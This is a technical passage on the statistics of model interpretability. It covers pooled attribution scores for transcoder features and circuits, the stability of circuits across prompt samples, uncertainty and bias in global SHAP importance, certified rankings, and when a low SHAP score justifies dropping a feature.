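Ameisen and colleagues pool attributions for connections between features. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to all later ones. On a given token, the direct attribution from a source feature $i$ to a later target feature $j$ is the source's activity $a_i$ times a fixed virtual weight $V_{ij}$, which measures how well the pattern the source writes matches the pattern the target reads.

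Pooling is still useful even though virtual weights don't depend on the prompt. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

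Their remedy is to include how often the features are active together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the attribution over all tokens, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\bigr]\,V_{ij}$$

The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activity often has mixed meanings:

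$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Activities are never negative, so a connection's attribution has the same sign on every token, and the attributions don't cancel when averaged. ERA and TWERA differ mainly in how they treat zeros. If the target always has the same activity when it is active, TWERA equals ERA divided by the share of tokens on which the target is active. ERA then works like a mean over all tokens, and TWERA like a mean over the target's active tokens.

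In the next example, the target has an activity of 2 on 100 of 10,000 tokens.

| Source | Virtual weight | Active together with the target | Source's activity there | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.00 | Never | – | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.50 | On 50 tokens | 4 | 0.01 | 1 |
| R | 0.05 | On 100 tokens | 40 | 0.02 | 2 |

Both scores remove P, which has by far the largest virtual weight. For the game feature, ranking by TWERA produced many more connections that made sense. But R comes first despite its tiny weight, and Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. So besides filtering out interference, TWERA can move connections with tiny weights up the ranking.

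It also handles inhibition badly, because a source that switches the target off completely is never active at the same time as the target and so scores zero, like P. Both scores leave out effects that pass through attention heads.

### How stable the pooled scores are

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, a new sample of prompts should give nearly the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement from the original prompts) and repeated the whole procedure for finding the circuit on each.

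They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

If two circuits of 100 connections each have an index of 0.561 between them, they share about 72 connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, so the average circuit is well below that. The rows are not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

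Part of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, and with EAP estimates it often exceeded the mean. The cut-off adds to the instability, since a small change in score can move a borderline connection in or out of the circuit.

How scores are combined also matters. The next table compares EAP-IG circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model when scores are combined by sum or by median. The numbers of shared connections are calculated from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

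| Task | Connections, sum | Connections, median | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Verb agreement | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| Later year | 16 | 10 | At most 3 |

For the year task, the two circuits have almost nothing in common, yet each one's answers differed from the full model's on 20% of prompts. For the other tasks, the answers differed on 69% or 75% of prompts with either statistic, so those circuits hardly reproduce the model. They are also so small that one or two connections make a large difference.

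Better attribution estimates can help. CEAP, a method from Wu and colleagues, changes how EAP-IG weights the gradients along the path between the two prompts. Suppose a component's activity stays at 0 in the first half of the path and rises to 2 in the second, and the gradients are 5 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in its own half, which gives 0 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 2. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, using four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's.

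More prompts won't help if the model uses different circuits for them. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each prompt separately in GPT-2 small's verb task, and the sentence templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. An average over both groups may not describe either one, as with feature C's overall score in the ten-row table.

### Votes over prompts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) pools by voting. Li and Subramani took 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks and kept the top 10% of components for each prompt. A component joined the task's circuit if it was kept for at least half of the prompts. They then measured how much of a single prompt's circuit the task's circuit contained, using EAP-IG in five models.

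| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Heads and blocks look very stable largely because the same ones score highly for every task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another attribution method had an index of only 0.23. Neurons are much more specific to a task but vary from prompt to prompt. In the one model that Li and Subramani tested, sparse features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

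*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices used to find a circuit, including the sample of prompts, and measured how much the resulting circuits differed. Their instability score was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The circuits therefore carry real information, but this result comes from one model and one task.

### Selecting connections by the sign of their scores

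Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to use the instability of attribution scores to improve circuits. They used *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. Across ten samples of prompts, scores changed sign for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on the indirect object task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

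To filter out such connections, they computed each connection's EAP-IG score on $\tau = 10$ bootstrap samples. They kept it if the following interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold:

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. The standard deviation between bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of the pooled score, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval too narrow and the test too lenient. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 and excludes zero, but without the division it would run from −0.10 to 0.30. Taking more bootstrap samples would narrow the interval further, even with no new prompts.

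The benchmark has two measures, both based on how much of the model's behaviour circuits of different sizes reproduce. CPR rewards finding components that help with the task, and the benchmark ranks connections by signed score for it. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, including harmful components, and the ranking uses absolute scores. These are the validation results with and without the filter:

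| Model and task | CPR without (higher is better) | CPR with | CMD without (lower is better) | CMD with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
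| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter improved CPR in all six cases but made CMD worse in four, in one case by a factor of 11. When Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a new way of assembling the circuit, CPR on the test data improved in four of six cases. They did not report whether the filtered circuits overlap more from one sample of prompts to the next.

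## How uncertain pooled scores and rankings are

A mean absolute attribution is an estimate, and it can be wrong for three separate reasons:

- **The sample of examples.** Other rows from the same population would give a different average.
- **The explainer.** Software that samples groups of features or reference rows produces slightly different attributions each time it runs.
- **The fitted model.** A model trained on other data, or from another random starting point, may use the features differently.

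An auditor who wants to know what a bank's existing model does can ignore the error from fitting, because that model is the one under study. A scientist who uses a model to find out which genes influence a disease has to account for all three sources of error.

### What a bootstrap over rows captures

The easiest check is to draw perhaps 1,000 bootstrap samples of the attribution table's rows, each as long as the table, and recompute every score on each sample. The spread of each score across the samples shows how much it depends on which examples were used.

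In the ten-row table, a resample leaves out row 1 with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In those resamples, B's score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, below A and D, which always score 0.3 and 0.2. Features with few covered rows also tend to have unstable scores.

The bootstrap captures explainer errors that are independent from row to row, because they add to the spread between rows. It misses any error that all rows share, such as the error from comparing every row with the same 100 reference rows. That error shows up only when one reruns the explainer with different reference rows.

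In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared this error with the effect of retraining. They changed either the random seed for training or the one for drawing 100 reference rows, and kept the other fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets (392 and 988 rows), while redrawing the reference rows changed them more on the two large ones (about 45,000 rows each). In one case, two runs on the same model and the same loan applicant gave top-three lists with no feature in common. These results concern single predictions, and pooling averages out some of the variation.

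A bootstrap over rows doesn't measure uncertainty in the fitted model, because every attribution in the table comes from that one model. Significance tests on SHAP values have the same limitation. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) test whether genes and other features matter for the survival of 169 colorectal cancer patients, and point out that their results are conditional on the trained model.

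Retraining can change a ranking considerably. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings of 47 features for 190 pairs of training seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.92 for a linear model and between 0.76 and 0.79 for two tree ensembles, whose many near-zero features changed places at random. The tree ensembles' top-five lists were more stable, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, so two lists usually shared four or five features. For a neural network, the average index was 0.38, or two to three shared features.

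### Intervals that include the fitted model

To include the error from fitting, one can refit the model on resampled training data and compute the global scores each time. Golchian and Wright use this approach in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, with 15 refits as the recommended number. They average the $k$ scores of a feature and estimate the variance of that average as

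$$\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)v$$

Here $v$ is the variance among the $k$ scores, and $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of test and training examples in each refit. The usual formula has only $1/k$ because it assumes the refits are independent. These refits share much of their data, and the extra term approximately corrects for that.

With 15 refits, a test set a quarter the size of the training set and a standard deviation of 0.03 among the scores, a 95% interval extends 0.036 on either side of the average, compared with only 0.017 without the correction term. In Golchian and Wright's simulations, uncorrected intervals generally missed the true value too often.

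The true value in these simulations is the average score over many models trained in the same way. If the training method systematically gives a feature too much weight, the interval will be centred on the wrong score. Refitting can also take a long time, so *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes attribution intervals that require no retraining, as a proxy for how much attributions would vary between refits.

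### How noise becomes importance

None of these intervals corrects an error that comes from taking absolute values. If a feature's true attribution is zero in every row, and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation $s$, the signed errors cancel in the average. Their absolute values do not, and the mean absolute attribution approaches

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\,s$$

Adding rows makes this score more precise but doesn't correct it. With $s = 0.1$, the score is about 0.080, although the true value is zero. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.068 to 0.092 with 100 rows and from 0.079 to 0.081 with 10,000, so both intervals exclude the true value.

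The bias is smaller for features with large attributions, because errors rarely change their sign. The next table gives the expected score for a feature with the same true attribution in every row.

| True attribution | Expected mean absolute attribution | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 *s* | 0.80 *s* |
| 0.5 *s* | 0.90 *s* | 0.40 *s* |
| 1 *s* | 1.17 *s* | 0.17 *s* |
| 2 *s* | 2.02 *s* | 0.02 *s* |

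Noise therefore makes weak features look more alike. It can also reverse their order if some columns are noisier than others. A feature with a true attribution of zero and an error of $s = 0.3$ would score 0.24 and outrank D, which scores 0.20 in the ten-row table.

Switching to another statistic doesn't solve the problem. The median absolute attribution approaches 0.67$s$, and the mean square approaches $s^2$.

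Some explainers avoid the bias for features that the model doesn't use, because they compare the model's output with and without the feature and the difference is always zero. KernelSHAP instead estimates all attributions together in one regression, so sampling error from other features can give an unused feature a nonzero attribution.

### How to remove the bias

The direct way to reduce the bias is to make each attribution more accurate. An exact algorithm has no sampling error. With a sampling algorithm, $s$ is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of model runs per row, so halving the bias takes four times as many runs. With a fixed budget, explaining fewer rows with more runs each can be better. The next table divides a million model runs in two ways, assuming that 100 runs per row give $s = 0.1$.

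| Rows | Runs per row | Score when the true attribution is zero | Standard error for a feature whose absolute attributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.016 |

Another remedy is to run the explainer twice, with independent random draws, and multiply the two attributions in each row. If the true attribution is $a$ and the errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the product $(a+e_1)(a+e_2)$ averages $a^2$, because independent errors cancel. The mean of these products estimates the mean squared attribution without bias. The mean absolute attribution has no equally simple correction. Subtracting 0.80$s$ from every score would be right for features with no effect but take too much from the others.

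Errors in the fitted model cause the same bias. A model can learn a small accidental slope for a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome, and the slope's absolute size then counts as importance. Training on more data helps, but explaining more rows doesn't.

Averaging over refits helps only if one averages the signed attributions before taking absolute values. With 15 models whose errors are independent and have $s = 0.1$, the average of the 15 mean absolute attributions is still about 0.080 for an irrelevant feature. Averaging the 15 signed attributions in each row before taking absolute values lowers the score to about 0.021. The drop is smaller in practice because models trained on overlapping data share some of their errors.

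### Inference about the data-generating process

Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for global SHAP scores that describe the process behind the data instead of one fitted model. They start from the function $\mu_0(x)$, the true average outcome among examples with feature values $x$. Let $\phi(x)$ be a feature's marginal SHAP value for that function. The quantities they estimate are

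$$\theta_1=\mathbb{E}\,|\phi(X)|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_2=\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. Two banks with the same kind of customers but different models would have the same $\theta_1$ for income. An auditor checking whether one bank's model relies on income should therefore not use these intervals.

Replacing the unknown $\mu_0$ with a fitted model biases the score. If the estimated SHAP value is $\hat\phi=\phi+d$, its square is $\phi^2+2\phi d+d^2$, and the middle term is proportional to the error $d$. The usual confidence interval is therefore valid only if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, which is generally impossible.

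Whitehouse and colleagues add $2\hat\phi(\phi-\hat\phi)$ to the squared estimate $\hat\phi^2$. This cancels the middle term of its expansion, $2\phi d$, and leaves $\phi^2-d^2$, where $d=\hat\phi-\phi$ is the estimation error. If the true SHAP value is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, the plain square is 1.21 and the corrected one is 0.99.

The correction contains the unknown $\phi$, so the method estimates it from pairs of examples. For each pair, it computes

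$$\hat\phi(X)^2+2\hat\phi(X)\bigl[\hat\psi(X,X')-\hat\phi(X)\bigr]+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl[Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr]$$

Here $\hat\psi(X,X')$ is the fitted model's SHAP value for the example $X$, with the other example $X'$ as the only reference. The last part uses the actual outcome $Y'$ to correct errors in the fitted model $\hat\mu$, and the weight $\hat\alpha$ reflects how much an error at $X'$ affects the score. The final estimate is the average over all pairs, with each example used in both roles. The fitted functions have to come from separate data.

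With these corrections, the error in the estimated SHAP values only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is a weaker requirement than shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 examples, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01, though these numbers illustrate the difference in rates and are not accuracy targets.

### The corner at zero

The mean absolute attribution is harder because the slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The correction uses this slope, so a tiny error in a SHAP value near zero can reverse the correction. Many SHAP values may be close to zero, since a feature often matters for only some examples.

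Whitehouse and colleagues round off the corner by replacing $|u|$ with

$$|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the result is close to $\beta u^2$ near zero and close to $|u|$ further away. A larger $\beta$ gives a sharper bend.

| Absolute SHAP value | Smoothed, β = 10 | Smoothed, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

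The smoothed score is slightly too low, so $\beta$ has to grow with the sample size $n$ to make this error negligible. If $\beta$ grows too fast, the corner at zero returns. The range of allowed growth rates depends on how many SHAP values are very small but not zero. The theory assumes that, for some positive $\delta$, the density of absolute SHAP values at a small distance $t$ from zero is at most a constant times $t^{\delta-1}$. Then $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/(2+2\delta)}$ and more slowly than $n^{1/2}$.

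For 10,000 examples, the lower and upper limits on $\beta$ are 10 and 100 when $\delta=1$, where the density stays bounded. They are about 66 and 100 when $\delta=0.1$, where tiny SHAP values can be very common. These limits are again growth rates, not exact cut-offs. Analysts don't know $\delta$, and a $\beta$ near the upper limit is valid for more values of $\delta$ but requires more accurate SHAP estimates.

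Whitehouse and colleagues' method allows any share of the SHAP values to be exactly zero. If all of them are zero, the estimated variance goes to zero and the usual interval may be too narrow. The method then sets a minimum for the variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. It also requires that combinations of feature values from different examples can occur in the data, which rules out strict dependencies between features.

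Their simulations tested a related method for estimating individual SHAP values, with five features and 500 to 20,000 examples. With corrections and both steps fitted on all the data, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 at the smallest sample size to 0.141 at the largest. Without corrections and with the data split between the steps, it fell from 1.745 to 0.288. The corrections consistently improved accuracy. The simulations didn't measure how often the 95% intervals contain the true global score, so the intervals' reliability in realistic samples is still unknown.

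### Certifying the order of features

People who look at a bar chart of importance scores usually care more about the order than about the exact values. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a way to certify the top of a ranking. Their test takes into account that the leading feature may owe its place to luck, by asking how likely such a lead would be given that the feature came first. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test certifies the leader if

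$$\frac{\hat I_1-\hat I_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

Here $\hat I_1$ and $\hat I_2$ are the two highest scores, SE is each score's standard error, and $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. When $\alpha$ is 5%, the threshold on the right is 1.96. The procedure then compares the second feature with those below it and continues until a comparison fails. The probability that all certified ranks are correct is at least $1-\alpha$.

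For scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.37, each with a standard error of 0.03, the first ratio is 2.36 and the second is 0.71, so the procedure certifies first place and stops. A variant certifies which features belong in the top five, but not their order.

An analyst may want to keep sampling until the ranking is certain. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch would certify wrong rankings too often, so Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks. When StableSHAP can't separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two scores, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

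The experiments used neural networks on five datasets. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 examples from each dataset 50 times and treated the most common ranking as the correct one. The certification procedures never exceeded the permitted error rate, but they often certified very little. On the German Credit data at a 5% error rate, they couldn't certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the examples.

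These were rankings for single predictions, where the only error came from the explainer. Goldwasser and Hooker say that the method also works for pooled scores, including the mean absolute attribution, but the assumptions are harder to meet there:

- The scores must be unbiased. Noise inflates mean absolute attributions, so with enough rows the test could certify that a noisy, irrelevant feature ranks above D.
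- The scores should be independent, but pooled scores come from the same rows. If one feature tends to have large attributions where another has small ones, the gap between their scores varies more than the formula assumes. A bootstrap that resamples whole rows keeps this relationship.
- The scores must be roughly normal. B's score, which depends on one row in ten, is not. AICO's interval for the median avoids this assumption.

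A certificate based on one attribution table also applies only to the model that produced it.

### The φ-Table

The usual bar chart doesn't show how uncertain the scores are or whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. Kim and colleagues propose replacing it with the φ-Table, which lists the features with the highest mean absolute attributions and gives a coefficient for each from the linear model described earlier, which is fitted to the predictions. All variables are on a common scale, and each coefficient has a confidence interval that allows the errors to vary in size between examples. The table also reports fidelity, the share of the variance in predictions that the linear model reproduces, and stability, a measure of how little the coefficients change across resamples of the rows.

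The stability score is the average of $1/(1+D)$ over the resamples, where $D$ is the relative change in the coefficients. It is 1 if the coefficients never change and 0.5 if the change is always as large as the coefficients.

The next table shows an example for a random forest that predicts house prices in California. Its fidelity is 0.765.

| Feature | Mean absolute attribution | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
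|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but the table does not show that it raises or lowers predicted prices overall. A bar chart would hide this lack of a clear direction.

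Kim and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known effects. In 100 repetitions, it always found the correct sign for features with a real linear effect. For features without a clear direction, it wrongly assigned one in about 7% of cases. They then used seven real datasets, four of which appear below. For the first column of numbers, they generated the outcomes themselves and compared the intervals with reference coefficients from the full sample. The other columns use the real outcomes.

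| Dataset | Intervals containing the reference coefficient | Top features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 99% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Airfoil noise | 99% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Bike sharing | 97% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| California housing | 75% | 88% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Higher fidelity does not guarantee more stable coefficients. The linear model reproduces much more of the California predictions than of the bike-sharing ones, but its coefficients are less stable for the California data. The intervals are also least reliable for the California data, where only 75% contained the reference coefficient instead of the intended 95%.

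The φ-Table's intervals apply to the coefficients, so the importance scores and their order have no measure of uncertainty. The intervals also don't account for the selection step, and the resampling keeps the selected features fixed. With a different sample of rows, the feature in fifth place might not appear in the table. A bootstrap interval for each importance score, and the share of resamples in which the feature reaches the top five, would measure this uncertainty for a given model. Showing how the table would change with another model requires refitting.

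## Whether a low score justifies dropping a feature

Analysts often use global scores to decide which features to remove from a model. The dementia study *ITU-DESC*, for example, began with 7,977 candidate features. It first removed every feature whose mean absolute attribution was zero in all five rounds of cross-validation.

A score can be misleadingly low because of noise, the choice of reference or a limit in the software. But even if the SHAP values are exact and cover every possible real example, a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*.

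### Zero SHAP values on a ring

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example in which a feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every data point, even though the function's output clearly varies with that feature. The data have two features, and all the points lie on a ring. Marginal SHAP mixes feature values from different examples, which produces points off the ring, and the outputs at those points can cancel the effects on the ring.

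Suppose the data contain only the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), equally often, and the function is $x_1(1-4x_2^2)$. The table shows its output for all nine combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when each can be −1, 0 or 1.

| | $x_2=-1$ | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=-1$ | 3 | −1 (real) | 3 |
| $x_1=0$ | 0 (real) | 0 | 0 (real) |
| $x_1=1$ | −3 | 1 (real) | −3 |

The average output over the real points is zero. To explain the point (1, 0), SHAP adds the features in both orders:

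- If $x_1=1$ comes first, SHAP fills in $x_2$ from the data. Half of the real points have $x_2=0$, which gives an output of 1, and half have $x_2=\pm1$, which gives −3. The average is −1, so the contribution is −1.
- If $x_1=1$ comes second, $x_2=0$ is already in place and the average output is zero. Adding $x_1=1$ raises it to 1, so the contribution is +1.

The SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore zero, as it is at the other three real points. The mean absolute attribution is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Yet the output equals $x_1$ at all four real points. Dropping $x_1$ because it has the lower score would remove all the useful information, and $x_2$ could be dropped without losing any.

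Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. They required the first feature's SHAP values to be zero at the real points and maximised the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in that feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes other models in which a relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero.

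We can't tell from these constructed examples how often trained models behave this way. Exact cancellation at every real point seems unlikely by accident. But if the training data don't include the corner combinations, they don't determine what a model does there, and someone could exploit this on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

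### Shuffling the columns

The remedy is to also compute SHAP values for the artificial combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. In the four-point example, it contains all nine combinations.

They prove that a function doesn't depend on a feature anywhere in the extended distribution if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere in it. Every real example is also a possible combination in the extended distribution, so such a feature is safe to drop from the existing model. The main steps of the proof are:

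1. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is $A_if-B_if$. The first term is a weighted average of the outputs for groups that contain the feature, and the second is the same average for groups without it.
2. $B_if$ can't depend on the feature, because SHAP fills in its value from the data. If all the SHAP values are zero, then $A_if=B_if$, so $A_if$ doesn't depend on the feature either.
3. The operation $A_i$ turns functions that don't use the feature into other functions that don't use it. It also never gives the same result for two different functions, so it can be reversed.
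4. Reversing $A_i$ shows that $f$ itself doesn't use the feature.

Step 3 is the difficult one. One of the groups in $A_i$ contains all $d$ features, so the average includes $f$ itself with a weight of $1/d$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that studies operations whose order matters, to show that the other groups can't cancel this term.

To apply the result, an analyst shuffles each column of the data independently, computes SHAP values on the shuffled table and averages their absolute values. The shuffled rows have to serve as both the examples and the reference data. The SHAP software doesn't need to be changed.

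In the four-point example, $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −2 or +2 at each of the four corners. The corners make up a quarter of the extended distribution, so the score of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Scores close to zero

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose a model has $d$ features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the extended distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that doesn't use that feature approximates the model's outputs with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

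With 10 features and a score of 0.001, the bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a weak guarantee, because always predicting 0.5 keeps the mean squared error at or below 0.25. The table shows when the bound reaches 0.25.

| Features | Bound for a score of 0.001 | Score above which the bound is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
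| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000025 |

We can see where the bound is loose by deriving it from the earlier formula for mean squared SHAP values. That formula applies because the features in the extended distribution are independent. With $\sigma_S^2$ for the variance of the part of the model that belongs to group $S$, the smallest possible error without feature $i$ is

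$$\sum_{S\ni i}\sigma_S^2\;\le\;d^2\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|^2}\;=\;d^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi_i^2\;\le\;d^2\,\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_i|$$

The last step replaces squares with absolute values, which are at least as large because the SHAP values lie between −1 and 1. This can make the bound much looser. If a model has 30 features and one of them has an absolute SHAP value of 0.001 in every row, the final bound is 0.9, but the bound from the mean square is 0.0009. It therefore makes sense to compute the mean square on the shuffled data as well.

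The first step allows for interactions among all $d$ features. If no interaction involves more than three features, the factor $d^2$ can be replaced by 9. This holds, for example, for a sum of decision trees that each use at most three features.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. The bound holds even if KernelSHAP's results are far from the true SHAP values. The proof covers the version that keeps all features, so relying on it requires switching off the software's default limit of ten features.

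### Limits of the guarantee

The bound applies to the average error on shuffled data, and the error on real data can be much larger. Suppose ten yes/no features always match in the real data, so that half of the rows are all "yes" and the rest are all "no". A model outputs 1 if all ten features are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Without the first feature, the best function for the shuffled data outputs 0.5 when the other nine are "yes". Its squared error is 0.25 in two of the 1,024 equally likely combinations, or about 0.0005 on average. In the real data, the same error occurs in half of the rows, so the average is 0.125.

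Shuffling can also lead people to keep features that are irrelevant in practice. In the four-point example, $x_2$ has a score of 0.5 on the shuffled data, although $x_1$ alone determines the output at every real point. So it is safe to drop a feature from the existing model if it scores zero on shuffled data, but a high score doesn't show that the feature is needed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend their procedure as a first choice for selecting features, and say that better methods exist. They wanted to make an existing practice safer. They list ten scientific studies that used mean absolute SHAP values, and note that in most of them the researchers focused on the top features and were cautious about discarding the rest.

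### Influence and predictive value

Even a perfect measure of what a model uses doesn't show whether a feature improves its predictions. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1$, but the model predicts $x_1+x_2$, where $x_2$ is independent noise. This could happen if the model learned an accidental pattern from a small training set. If both features are standard normal, their SHAP values are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each has a mean absolute attribution of about 0.80.

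The result is different if we divide up the reduction in squared error instead of the prediction. SHAP replaces a missing feature's effect with its average effect, which is zero here.

| Features available | Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 |
| Both | $x_1+x_2$ | 1 |

Adding $x_1$ reduces the error by 1 whether it comes first or second, so its share is +1. Adding $x_2$ increases the error by 1 in either order, so its share is −1. The shares add up to zero because the full model is no better than always predicting the average. Dropping $x_2$ would reduce the model's error to zero, even though $x_2$ has a high mean absolute attribution.

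A feature with small attributions can also reduce the model's loss substantially in some cases. Suppose a feature raises the predicted probability of a rare disease from 0.0001 to 0.001 in patients who turn out to have it. Its attribution on the probability scale is tiny. But a common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and the feature reduces this loss by 2.3 for each of these patients.

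Some researchers therefore report both kinds of score. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses permutation importance to measure each feature's contribution to predictive performance and SHAP to measure its effect on the predictions.

### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, turned the division of loss into a general method called SAGE, for Shapley additive global importance. For each group of features $S$, it measures how much the model's average loss falls when it receives those features:

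$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the loss, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction and $f_S$ is the average prediction given the features in $S$. SAGE applies Shapley's rule to $v_f$. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss, and a negative score means the feature makes the model worse on average.

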